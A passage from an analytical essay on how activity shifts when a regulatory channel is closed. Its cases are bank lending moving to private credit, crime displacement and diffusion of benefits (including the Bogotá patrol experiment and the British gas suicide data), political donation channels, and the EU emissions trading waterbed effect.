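Some risk can return to the banks in this way. Suppose a nonbank lends $100 to an indebted company, using $30 from its own investors and $70 borrowed from a bank. If the company repays $80, the investors lose $20 and the bank loses nothing. If it repays only $60, the investors lose $30 and the bank loses $10. A bank that had made the whole loan would have lost $20 in the first case and $40 in the second. Measured by the bank's losses, the displacement ratio is therefore 0 in the mild case and 0.25 in the severe one.

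That calculation is for a single loan. If the bank uses the money it saved to finance more nonbanks, its total exposure to a severe recession could be as large as before. Seru (2019), one of Buchak's co-authors, argues that anyone assessing a rule has to study its effects on banks and shadow banks together. Someone who looked only at the large banks would see the fall in their leveraged lending as a simple success.

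### Nonbank finance and private credit today

The Financial Stability Board (2025), a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, found that nonbanks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as those of banks.

These figures show very little about loans that left banks, because the total includes pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares, and rising share prices accounted for over 85% of the growth in equity funds. The Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) also gives a narrower total of $76.3 trillion for activities that may carry risks like those of banks. Funds whose investors might rush to withdraw hold more than three-quarters of that. Finance companies and others that lend using short-term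 funding held only $6.1 trillion, and their assets grew by 5.5%, not much faster than those of banks (4.7%).

*Private credit* is closer to the business that banks gave up. It consists mainly of loans that investment funds make directly to medium-sized companies. The Financial Stability Board put the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in 2024 and attributed its growth partly to tighter bank rules, according to The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks' growing private credit ties*. A trade association puts the market at $3.5 trillion. The estimates differ so much partly because regulators have no standard definition of private credit.

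Banks also lend to these funds. Bentzien's *FSB warnt vor Risiken durch Private Credit* reports that the Financial Stability Board's members could identify about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit funds, including money the funds had not yet borrowed. The Business Times' *Global watchdog FSB unveils action plan on private-credit risks* (2026) gives industry estimates of $270 billion to $500 billion. Even the highest figure is small beside the banks' total assets, but it leaves out indirect links. For example, a bank may lend to a company that also owes money to a private credit fund, so the company's failure could hurt both lenders.

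### Whether looser rules would bring lending back

Bankers and politicians who want looser capital rules often argue that stricter ones have driven lending out of banks. If so, relaxing the rules might bring some of that lending back. The recent push for deregulation has produced little direct evidence on this, but older research gives some indications.

If regulation caused 60% of the growth in shadow mortgage lending, undoing the new rules would probably reverse less than 60% of that growth, because the online lenders have since built up their systems and customers. The growth that came from better technology would presumably remain.

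*The geographic flow of bank funding and access to credit* (2024) suggests that banks aren't ready to take over most nonbank loans on their present terms. In its model, nonbank lenders, or shadow banks, make 54.7% of loans by value. If they disappeared, banks and other deposit-takers would increase their own lending by only 7.8%, replacing roughly 6% of what the shadow banks had lent, and total lending would fall by about half. This result doesn't show how banks would respond to cheaper capital, which might make them more willing to lend.

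A later model by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues gives a similar result. Once the model allowed lending to move between banks and shadow banks, changes in capital requirements affected total lending much less than quantitative easing (large bond purchases by a central bank) did. Lower requirements could still move many loans back to banks without creating many new ones.

Lenient rules for banks can also increase activity outside them. In 2004, American regulators decided not to require full capital for assets in conduits, and banks then expanded their conduits. Similarly, if regulators cut the capital a bank needs for a loan to a private credit fund, the bank might lend more to the fund instead of competing with it.

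### Who bears the losses

Critics of bank capital rules say the risk has only moved to lenders that regulators can't see. Defenders reply that it has moved to people better placed to bear it. A bank owes its depositors a fixed sum that they can demand at any time, so even a rumor of losses can start a run. A traditional private credit fund locks up its investors' money for years. If its loans go bad, the investors lose money, but they can't force the fund to sell everything at once.

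The conduits fit the critics' case almost perfectly, because their investors could leave within weeks and the banks had promised to pay them. Private credit is too different for the same conclusion to apply. The Financial Stability Board leaves most private credit lenders out of its narrower total because they are not generally prone to runs, and it estimates banks' exposure to them at under 0.5% of bank assets.

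That protection is weakening, though. Individual investors, mostly wealthy ones, supply about 13% of the money in private credit, up from almost none a decade earlier, and many of their funds let them withdraw at set times. In the weeks before May 2026, KKR, Apollo, BlackRock and Blue Owl all limited such withdrawals. As intended, the limits kept the funds from having to sell their loans in a hurry. But investors who can't withdraw their money may hesitate to invest more, and companies that depend on these funds may then struggle to borrow.

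Losses can also reach people who never chose to invest in private credit, because life insurers may hold about 10% of their portfolios in it. The Standard reports that five asset managers account for about a third of loan commitments across private credit and private equity. In their 2018 slides, Irani and colleagues list nonbanks' limited access to government support in a crisis as another drawback. This limited access is good for taxpayers as long as governments actually refuse to help, but it can make a credit shortage worse.

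On balance, the defenders have the better case about funds with long-term money and modest bank loans, but the critics are probably closer to the truth about funds that promise easy withdrawals or borrow heavily. Nobody knows how much of the market each kind of fund makes up, because regulators lack consistent data on individual funds and loans. In autumn 2026, European regulators named private credit as one of the main vulnerabilities of the EU's financial system (European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026)).

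### The boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart described a "boundary problem" in financial regulation. When a rule constrains the companies it covers, it makes them less profitable, so business moves to companies it does not cover. In a panic, people move their money back to the protected banks, and the outside lenders lose their funding when borrowers need it most. A rule that did not reduce banks' profits would avoid this, but it would probably not make banks much safer.

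When lending moves outside banks, the financial system also becomes harder to monitor. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a research survey, notes that shadow banking can expand when rules on banks tighten, and that many of its trades may be known only to the two parties. Even the figures for regulated banks can mislead. Goodhart's law holds that a statistic tends to become unreliable once authorities use it as a target. Acharya and colleagues apply this law to conduits, which let a bank keep its official capital ratio steady while its real equity fell relative to everything it had guaranteed.

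One remedy is to regulate companies by what they do, whether or not they are legally banks. A fund that borrowed for 30 days to make five-year loans would need as much equity as a bank doing the same, while a fund that lent only money its investors had committed for ten years would need much less. The Financial Stability Board already sorts nonbanks this way, for example by whether investors can withdraw quickly or whether a lender depends on short-term funding. Its classification helps governments monitor risk but doesn't require any company to hold capital.

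Spain and Portugal give some reason to think that regulating by function can work. They set the same capital requirement for assets on and off the balance sheet, so their banks had nothing to gain from conduits. Regulators elsewhere also tried to regulate by function when they distinguished credit guarantees from liquidity guarantees, but banks got around the distinction by changing the definition of default. To regulate by function, regulators therefore have to determine who bears the loss when an asset falls in value, which is much harder to check than whether a company has a banking license.

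American Banker's *Global nonbank sector surged in 2024* reports that American regulators have said they are looking for ways to bring nonbanks into the bank regulatory system. That could reduce the advantage of lending outside the system. It could also lead investors to expect the government to rescue nonbanks as it has rescued banks, and taxpayers would then take on losses that fall on investors today.

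## Crime prevention and whether crime moves elsewhere

Lending moved out of banks partly because borrowers still wanted loans. Many criminologists used to expect crime to move for a similar reason. They thought people steal because of poverty, addiction or the company they keep, and a stronger lock changes none of these. A burglar who couldn't get into one house would try the next, so locks and patrols would only determine who the victim was. The hydraulic theory of political money relies on the same reasoning, which implies a displacement ratio of 1.

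Crime can move in six ways. Suppose that police begin patrolling a street where a man breaks into parked cars at night:

- Place: he breaks into cars a few streets away.
- Time: he comes back after the patrol has gone.
- Target: he switches from cars to delivery vans.
- Method: he stops smashing windows and learns to open the locks quietly.
- Offense: he takes up shoplifting.
- Offender: the police arrest him, and someone else starts breaking into the cars.

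An offender who is blocked may also give up. Later criminologists paid more attention to how offenders choose, and argued that a crime worth committing when it was easy may not be worth travelling for. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, says a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has improved its security.

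Crime may even fall in unprotected places, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Offenders rarely know exactly where a patrol's area ends, so they may avoid the surrounding streets too. Or they may decide that the whole neighborhood is no longer worth the trouble.

### Measuring what moves

Movement from place to place is the easiest form to measure, because police record where most crimes happen. Researchers usually compare three areas: the target area where the police or the city acted, a buffer zone around it, and a comparison area that the measure should not have affected. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three into a single number, the *weighted displacement quotient*, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). If *A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and comparison areas, with 0 for before and 1 for after,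 the quotient is

WDQ = (*B*₁ / *C*₁ − *B*₀ / *C*₀) / (*A*₁ / *C*₁ − *A*₀ / *C*₀)

Dividing by *C* takes out changes that affected the whole city. Suppose that crime was falling everywhere when the patrols began:

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected from the comparison area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 200 | 100 | 160 | −60 |
| Buffer | 300 | 264 | 240 | +24 |
| Comparison | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

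The quotient is (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.125 − 0.20), or −0.4. Crime in the buffer zone fell by 36 when it should have fallen by 60, so someone who looked only at whether it fell would miss the displacement. The patrols prevented 60 crimes in the target area, but 24 of them apparently moved to the buffer zone, so the patrols reduced crime across the city by 36.

The quotient equals the displacement ratio with its sign reversed, so a positive value means diffusion of benefits. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, applied the quotient to five public housing sites that authorities were rebuilding, using rings that reached 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. The results consistently indicated diffusion in Washington, D.C., but were mixed in Milwaukee, where some indicated displacement.

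The quotient is simple arithmetic, so it can't show whether a change was due to chance. Also, when crime in the target area has barely changed, the denominator is close to zero, and a few extra crimes in the buffer produce a very large quotient. Bowers and Johnson therefore insist that researchers can attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area.

### What the reviews found

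Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention (measures such as locks, cameras and street closures that make a crime harder or riskier). The evaluations contained 574 observations, since many covered several areas or kinds of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Only 13 studies had enough data to estimate the net effect. In those, when crime moved nearby, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction in the target area.

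The police guide breaks the observations down by form, with a total of 572:

| Form | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion are almost equally common overall only because of the figures for place, which account for nearly half of the observations. In each of the other four forms, displacement was more common than diffusion, and across all four it appeared in 28% of observations, compared with 17% for diffusion. Criminologists often cite the overall figures as evidence that diffusion is as likely as displacement, but these figures are a weaker guide to political influence than they seem, because a company that replaces donations with lobbying has changed its method and may not have moved anywhere.

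Finding displacement in 26% of observations is also different from finding a displacement ratio of 0.26. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded whether each observation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, so a slight shift could count as much as a complete one. They would also have missed some movement, such as offenders who took up internet fraud or went to a town whose police share no data.

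Reviews of police work reached similar conclusions. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies of measures such as extra patrols and crackdowns. Crime fell significantly in the target areas. The changes in surrounding areas were too small to distinguish from chance, although they leaned towards diffusion. Bowers and colleagues doubled the usual margin of error because the standard formula treats crimes as more independent of one another than they are. The guide also describes a British program to improve poor neighborhoods, in which researchers found diffusion of benefits in 23% of 383 buffer zones, displacement in 2%, and neither in the rest.

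This evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that all crime moves to nearby areas, but it is much less precise about how much does. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a patrol experiment in Minneapolis as its example, argues that ordinary evaluations are poor tests of displacement because researchers design them to detect the effect on the target area.

### The Bogotá experiment

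The strongest contrary evidence comes from Bogotá, Colombia, where a new mayor in 2016 wanted to concentrate police and city services on high-crime streets. Blattman, Green and colleagues (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to extra patrols, better services, both or neither. Each "street" was the stretch between two intersections. For eight months, police spent an extra 77 minutes a day on 756 of the streets, on top of the roughly 92 minutes that other streets received. The city assigned 201 streets to light repairs and cleaning, and 75 of these also got the extra patrols.

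Because the patrolled streets were chosen at random, the researchers could compare streets near them with similar streets farther away. They had to correct for geography, since a street in the crowded center would be near a patrolled street in almost any random draw. Without this correction and a suitable test of statistical significance, they would have greatly exaggerated how much crime had moved.

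Neither measure alone produced a statistically significant drop in crime on the streets that received it. Reported crime fell by 57% on the 75 streets that received both, but that result rests on few streets and did not hold up under other methods. In the 2018 revision of their paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) estimate that the two measures prevented about 102 crimes on the treated streets, while crime rose by about 928 on streets within 250 meters. That would be a net increase of 827 crimes, or about 2% of the city's total.

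Taken literally, these figures imply a displacement ratio of about 9, which displacement alone could hardly produce. Offenders would have had to commit 928 crimes on nearby streets in place of the 102 they gave up on the patrolled ones. More likely, the estimate of 928 is very uncertain. The extra patrols were associated with only 0.017 more crimes on each nearby street over eight months, but there were 52,095 such streets, so the total comes to 886. A tiny error in the estimate per street would therefore change the total by hundreds of crimes. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from 745 fewer crimes to 2,050 more.

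The experiment is more informative about how much total crime could have fallen. The published paper rules out a reduction of more than 2%, and a January 2019 draft with the same title, *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), gives the limit as 2% to 3%. This doesn't prove that the policy failed, because the treated streets were a very small part of the city. Streets in the experiment averaged about 1.2 reported crimes each over the eight months, so ending all crime on the 882 treated streets would have prevented roughly 1,000 crimes, or less than 3% of the total. A larger reduction would have required benefits to spread to the surrounding streets, so the experiment mainly rules out a large diffusion of benefits.

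That result is still important, because the city had adopted the policy on advice that benefits usually spread. It does not quite contradict the earlier research. A 2014 meta-analysis by Braga and colleagues found that crime near patrolled areas fell by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. The Bogotá estimates are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.12, so the earlier average is just inside the range. Blattman and colleagues also suspect that the earlier studies were less precise than reported. Of the 13 estimates in the meta-analysis, 8 had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, even though the typical study behind them covered fewer than 30 places.

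### Theft and violence

Property crime and violent crime seem to have responded differently in Bogotá. In the 2019 draft's estimates, property crimes rose by 990 across the city and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. The fall in violent crime included about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults, a 5% drop according to the draft's abstract. That drop was not statistically significant either, and it isn't mentioned in the published paper's abstract.

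Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to move elsewhere. A thief who sees a patrol still needs money, so he tries another street. Two men about to fight outside a bar may calm down if a police officer walks past, and are unlikely to fight somewhere else later. The city estimated that 81% of its homicides in 2015 resulted from fights, so patrols in the right places might prevent killings without moving them.

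The explanation is plausible and fits the police guide's prediction that people who offend for money will look for new targets more often than people who offend in anger. But nobody followed individual offenders in Bogotá. The researchers also tested several categories of crime without adjusting for the greater chance that one would stand out by accident.

If they are right, the policy may have been worthwhile even though total crime did not fall, because a mayor could reasonably accept several more stolen phones for each murder prevented.

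### Why small buffer zones can miss displacement

Most earlier studies looked for displaced crime within one or two blocks (about 100 to 150 meters). In Bogotá, researchers checked up to 500 meters away and found signs of displacement within 250. A circle with a radius of 125 meters has a quarter of the area of one with a radius of 250. Suppose patrols prevent 100 crimes and 40 of them move, spreading evenly over the larger circle. Researchers who searched only the smaller circle would find 10 of the 40 and report a displacement ratio of 0.1 instead of 0.4.

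Offenders probably spread out less evenly than this, because they prefer streets they know, which are often close to where they already operate. A small zone should therefore catch more than a quarter of the crimes that move. A very large zone would catch more of them but make the increase harder to detect, since forty extra crimes are easy to see among 200 but almost impossible to see among 5,000.

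Patrols can also look more effective than they were if thieves move from a patrolled street to one that researchers are using as a comparison, because crime rises there. This matters little when a city patrols 20 scattered corners, but when it patrols hundreds of streets, many comparison streets will be close to a patrolled one. Measuring crime in a buffer zone around each patrolled street would also miss a pickpocket who takes the bus to the other side of town.

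### Steering locks and domestic gas

Whether crime moves also depends on how many possible targets a measure covers. In the early 1960s West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, and car theft fell steeply. In Britain, manufacturers fitted them from 1971, but only to new cars. A Home Office study, *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew and colleagues, 1976), found that new cars made up 20.9% of the cars taken in London in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973. The total number taken did not fall, because thieves turned to older cars.

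In both countries, the locks protected the cars that had them. But a British thief who wanted a ride home, unlike a West German one, could usually find an older car nearby without a lock. Displacement in Britain should have shrunk over time as cars with locks replaced those without. A comparison of two countries a decade apart can't rule out other causes, but the change in which cars British thieves took is hard to explain without the locks.

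The second case concerns suicide, where many people would expect the motive to be strong enough to overcome almost any obstacle. In the early 1960s the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating contained carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. Over the following years, suppliers changed to gas that contained almost none. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, traced what happened in England and Wales:

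| | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides by domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| Suicides by other means | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| All suicides | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

If the whole increase in other suicides was displacement, the ratio was 324 / 2,345, or about 0.14. It may have been lower, because suicide was rising in most other European countries, so some of the 324 deaths might have happened anyway. It could also have been higher if suicides by other means would otherwise have fallen, for example because doctors were getting better at treating poisoning. But for the ratio to be near 1, something else would have had to cause a very large fall in suicides at exactly the time the gas changed.

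So a strong motive can be brief. Many suicidal crises pass, and someone who gets through one may never try again. The change also covered nearly everyone, because it came through the gas supply and nobody had to opt in. In Bogotá, by contrast, thieves needed money again every week, and most streets had no extra patrols.

### Companies and political groups

Most of the people in these studies acted alone, and many acted on impulse. Blattman and colleagues report that most offenders in Bogotá were individual young people and that organized crime committed little of the street crime. According to the police guide, career criminals are likely to put more effort than casual ones into finding new opportunities and learning new skills. A drug cartel is probably the nearest comparison to a company. Dell (2015), cited by Blattman and colleagues, found that when Mexico increased enforcement in some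 municipalities, trafficking moved to others nearby.

Companies and political groups nearly always have a sustained motive. A company that would lose $100 million a year under a new regulation has the same reason to oppose it every year, and it can pay people to look for another route full time. It may already employ lobbyists, lawyers and advertisers, so it knows the other routes, unlike a burglar who is discouraged by an unfamiliar area. The other route is also often legal, so a company that moves money from donations to lobbying may risk only bad publicity, whereas a thief who changes streets still risks arrest.

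People who seek influence can be patient, which is another reason to expect more displacement than crime research has found. The Bogotá researchers measured crime for eight months, and many evaluations have a short follow-up. That may be long enough to see whether pickpockets have moved, but a company might spend several years building a think tank or cultivating a regulator. Someone who measured the company's influence eight months after a donation cap could find a real reduction that later disappeared.

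Diffusion of benefits may also be rarer among companies, because it depends partly on offenders overestimating how far a measure reaches, and companies can ask lawyers what a rule covers. But after the GDPR took effect, websites cut outside vendors for American visitors too, although the law generally did not protect them. Companies, like burglars, can therefore become more cautious when they are unsure about a new rule, at least until they learn how strictly regulators will enforce it.

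Full displacement is still not inevitable for organizations, but the reviews' figures are better treated as a low estimate for them than as a forecast. Unlike British car thieves, who had no say in which cars should have steering locks, organizations can also influence what a rule covers. Card networks and financial firms lobbied Congress while it was deciding which card fees to cap, and the final cap did not apply to credit cards.

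## When closing one channel lowers the total

Across the eight cases, the displacement ratio ranges from about 0.14, for suicides after British homes switched to safer gas, to about 1, for the risk banks kept when they moved loans into conduits. The defeat of the AI moratorium fits least well because it did not close a channel.

| Restriction | Where activity went | Measured displacement | Visibility of the new channel | Time taken |
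|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on soft money for US parties | 527 groups and smaller donations to parties | 527 groups gained about half of the lost dollars | Donors disclosed, but voters could not punish the groups | One election cycle |
| Caps and bans on campaign donations | Lobbying, outside groups, issue campaigns | Incomplete for who won elections; no ratio | Often none | Same election cycle, for lobbying |
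| Defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws | Executive order, lawsuit, agency rules, election spending | No ratio, but apparently far below 1 | Mostly public | Five months to the executive order |
| Human review of automated decisions | Thresholds and flags that come before the review | No ratio; Polish clerks changed 0.58% of results | Low | None, because the earlier choices already existed |
| Limits on sharing personal data | Data that large platforms collect themselves | Google's share rose, but its services per website fell 5% | Low | One week, mostly reversed within seven months |
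| Caps on a platform's fees | Fees for the platform's other customers | 0.4 to over 0.9 for debit cards; no clear effect for mobile phones over a decade | High | One day to several years |
| Bank capital requirements | Conduits and nonbank lenders | About 1 for risk in conduits; between 0 and 1 for mortgages | Low | Three years for conduits, eight for mortgages |
| Crime and suicide prevention | Nearby streets, older cars, other methods | 0.14 for gas; some displacement in 26% of crime observations | High for nearby streets, low for new kinds of crime | Months for patrols |

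An average of these figures would be meaningless, because some measure dollars and others measure crimes or a bank's possible losses. The best numbers also come mostly from cases where the new channel is easy to see, such as account fees. Researchers usually have no ratio for issue campaigns and software thresholds, where displacement could be larger than anything they have measured.

### Dividing a budget between channels

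A simple model explains much of the variation. In it, a donor has 100 units of money to spend across three channels. Spending *x* on a channel gives her *a* × √*x* units of influence, where *a* is 3 for the best channel, 2 for the next and 1 for the weakest. Because of the square root, she has to spend four times as much on a channel to double the influence it gives her.

She does best when her last dollar buys the same influence everywhere. This happens when she divides the money in proportion to *a*², or 9 to 4 to 1, and her total influence is then

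√(100 × (9 + 4 + 1)) = √1400 = 37.4

If a law closes the best channel, she moves all the money she spent on it to the other two, and her total falls to √500, or 22.4. The closed channel had supplied 24.1 units, and she regains 9.0 of them through the other two.

| Channel closed | Money that moves | Influence removed | Influence regained | Ratio | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 64 | 24.1 | 9.0 | 0.37 | 22.4 |
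| Middle | 29 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 0.46 | 31.6 |
| Weakest | 7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.49 | 36.1 |
| Best and middle | 93 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 0.21 | 10.0 |

Someone who counted dollars would report full displacement in every row. Influence recovers much less, because the money goes into channels where the donor had already bought the easiest gains. If the channels that stay open supplied a fraction *r* of her influence before the closure, the ratio is

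*d* = √*r* / (1 + √*r*)

which is always below 0.5. That ceiling depends on the square root. If doubling the money in a channel raised its influence by 87% instead of 41%, the ceiling would be 0.9.

So far the donor has had to spend all 100 units on politics, which is the assumption most favorable to the hydraulic theory. If she can keep the money instead, and each unit of influence is worth about 5.3 units of money to her, she starts with the same division as before. But when the best channel closes, she keeps the 64 units she was spending there, because another unit spent in the other two channels buys no more influence than it did before. Her influence falls to 13.4, and the ratio is 0.

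That result depends on the channels being independent, and often they are not. A donor who already has a senator's attention through one channel has less need of another. In the extreme case, two channels do exactly the same job, but one costs 1 unit of money per unit of influence and the other costs 1.25. If the value she puts on influence is proportional to its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same to her, she will spend the same amount whatever influence costs. With 100 units of money, she buys 100 units of influence through the cheaper channel and, once that closes, 80 through the more expensive one. Her influence falls by 20%, and the ratio is 0.8.

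More generally, the ratio in this example is

*d* = (1 / 1.25)^*ε*

where *ε* is roughly the percentage by which she buys less influence when its cost rises by 1%. The logarithm makes *ε* equal to 1. If *ε* were 0.5, because she badly needed the influence, she would spend 12% more than before and still end up with 11% less of it. A researcher with only her accounts would report a backfire. For the ratio to reach 1 in this example, she would need either a second channel that cost no more than the first or a need so strong that cost made no difference.

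### What makes the ratio high or low

Replacing the closed channel with conduits cost banks very little extra. A liquidity guarantee let them keep nearly the same risk almost as cheaply as if there had been no capital rule. The exceptions were Spain and Portugal, where the guarantee saved no capital and banks set up no conduits. The extra cost was larger for political donors in California in 2006, when independent groups paid more than candidates for the same airtime. A higher cost matters less if rivals have to pay it too, as in Kaplan and Wettstein's version of the lobbying auction.

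How well the replacement does the same job seems to matter at least as much. An older car without a steering lock was as good as a new one to a British car thief, but other methods were evidently not equivalent to gas for most people in a suicidal crisis. Channels can also support each other, which would make the ratio negative. None of the eight cases gives a clear measurement of this for political influence, and the best evidence on American companies points the other way, since those that had reached the contribution limits lobbied more.

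Closing several channels together reduces influence by more than the sum of closing each alone. In the three-channel example, the donor loses 15.1 units of influence if only the best channel is closed and 5.8 if only the middle one is, for a sum of 20.9. If both are closed, she loses 27.4, because she can no longer turn to one when the other is closed. West Germany's steering-lock rule covered every car, and theft fell steeply. But covering many actors is not enough if the rule mainly restricts one way of doing something, as the GDPR did with data sharing between companies.

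A new channel is more likely to be worth building when the motive lasts. If a channel costs a company $10 million to set up and is then worth $2.5 million a year, the company comes out ahead only if it needs the channel for more than four years. A company that expects a rule to stay in force for a decade will build it. Someone who cares about a single election probably won't, though a person as rich as Tsakopoulos might. The tentative finding from Bogotá that violence moved less than theft fits this pattern.

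Once somebody has paid to set up a channel, other people can use it cheaply, as later donors to Tsakopoulos's committee did. Setup costs also make displacement hard to reverse, so online lenders would probably keep many of their customers if regulators relaxed the capital rules. Setup costs may also help explain the size of the increase in lobbying by companies that had reached the contribution limits, since a company can't hire a small fraction of a lobbying office to replace one donation, but this is only a guess.

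People can punish a company for using a channel they can see, as customers did when they boycotted Target. A hidden channel avoids this risk, so more influence should move into it. Researchers also have less to count in a hidden channel, so a low estimate of how much influence moved is most convincing where outsiders could have seen it move.

### Larger adjustments in the long run

People need time to find and build new channels, so a study that ends early can miss much of the displacement. Economists call the general version of this the Le Chatelier principle, which Paul Samuelson introduced to economics in 1947. In his version, a change in the price of a good affects demand more in the long run than in the short run. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extends the result to large price changes and to many problems unrelated to demand.

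*Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) shows that the Le Chatelier principle holds much more widely, as long as changing course is costly in the short run. Moving part of the way must not cost more than moving the whole way, but the cost can be a fixed fee or can grow with the size of the move. Suppose a company spends $1 million on lobbying, and a new cap on donations makes $2 million its best budget in the long run. In the short run it will choose something from $1 million to $2 million. It won't choose $3 million, because $2 million would give it a better result without costing more to adjust.

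Dekel and colleagues find that a series of short-lived decision makers who each ignore the future still adjust in the same direction, though perhaps more slowly. A company whose chief executives last only a few years could therefore still drift towards the open channel.

The company can overshoot if it has to move in large steps. If the only alternative to a total of $1 million is a lobbying contract that brings it to $2.2 million, the company may take the contract. The principle can also fail for a single channel when several new channels compete. After a cap, a company might hire extra lobbyists immediately, spend five years building a think tank, and then let some of the lobbyists go. A researcher who tracked only lobbying would see displacement rise and then fall, while the company's influence kept growing.

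Foreign trade gives an idea of how long adjustment can take. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) examines how trade responded when countries changed their standard tariffs. When a tariff added 1% to the cost of imports, trade fell by about 0.76% at first and by about 2% after 7 to 10 years. If displacement grew in the same proportion, a ratio of 0.3 soon after a donation cap would become about 0.8 a decade later. Political donors may well adjust faster than importers, since they have often built another channel by the next election, but most studies of displacement cover much less than ten years.

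However, two of these effects shrank over time: the rise in mobile bills after regulators capped termination rates, and the rise in concentration among website vendors after the GDPR. These cases don't contradict the principle, because it compares short and long responses to the same change in conditions, and here conditions changed again. People started calling between mobile phones, and websites stopped expecting fines. Actors adapt to a rule over time, but the market can also change enough to make their old way around the rule less useful.

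### When something really is conserved

If some law fixed the total amount of influence, closing one channel could only move it around. A few systems do have such a law. One is in control engineering, where a controller measures how far a machine has strayed and corrects it. Engineers use the *sensitivity*, *S*, for the size of a disturbance with the controller divided by its size without. Under certain conditions, including that the machine is stable without the controller, Bode's sensitivity integral holds that

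∫ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

over all frequencies *ω* from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces vibration and positive where it makes vibration worse, so the two areas have to cancel. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) describes the integral as a conserved quantity. Engineers also call this the waterbed effect, and Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the constraint to how much faster the system responds with the controller than without it.

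A controller that halves the vibration of a telescope over a range of 10 hertz must therefore increase it elsewhere, for example by 41% over a range of 20 hertz. The telescope's total shaking can still fall, because the integral conserves an area on a logarithmic graph rather than the shaking itself. An engineer can often put much of the increase at frequencies where little disturbs the telescope. So the total harm can change even when a related quantity is conserved.

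A fixed cap on emissions is closer to the hydraulic theory. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System, power stations and factories need an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU decides how many allowances exist. If Germany closes a coal plant that would have emitted a million tons, other companies can use the million allowances its owner no longer needs. When the number of allowances is fixed, the displacement ratio is 1. Under a carbon tax it is 0, because closing the plant doesn't give anyone else permission to emit.

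Perino, Ritz and Van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, derive the cases in between. When the supply of allowances depends on their price, the waterbed effect is

*W* = *κ*D / (*κ*S + *κ*D)

where *κ*D and *κ*S measure how strongly the demand for allowances and the supply of them respond to price. A fixed cap has no supply response, so *W* is 1. If supply and demand respond equally, *W* is 0.5.

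Some emissions can also move before the allowance market reacts. If the Netherlands taxes its own power stations, it may import electricity from coal plants in other EU countries. These imports might offset half of the reduction, and the waterbed effect might then undo half of the rest, leaving only a quarter. Two moderate displacements in a row can add up to a large one, and the same could happen when political money passes through several channels.

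The EU's cap on total emissions is no longer strictly fixed. Under a 2018 reform, when companies hold many unused allowances, the EU auctions fewer and puts the difference into a reserve, then cancels whatever the reserve holds above a threshold. *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) explains that the long-term cap now depends on what happens in the market. When a coal plant closes early, more allowances go unused, the EU cancels more of them, and total emissions fall.

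When a government announces a closure far in advance, the effect can be the opposite. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper later, so they save fewer today, and the EU cancels fewer. In an illustration by Perino and colleagues, *W* is about 0.1 for a policy that reduces demand for allowances only in the early period and about 1.4 for one that reduces it only in the later period. At 1.4, a policy that cut demand for allowances by 10 million tons would raise total emissions by 4 million tons. The later version of the paper, *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2025), still finds that some national policies raise total emissions while others bring extra reductions elsewhere.

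Lawmakers can also change how much the system conserves. The EU has canceled more than 3 billion allowances since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop canceling them. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) warned in *Out of balance* that this would weaken the reserve's power to remove a surplus for good. In October, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold for them from 400 million allowances to 700 million. Parliament approved this on November 24, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*, but the member states still had to adopt it formally. The EU will probably cancel fewer allowances under the higher threshold, which would move displacement back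 towards 1.

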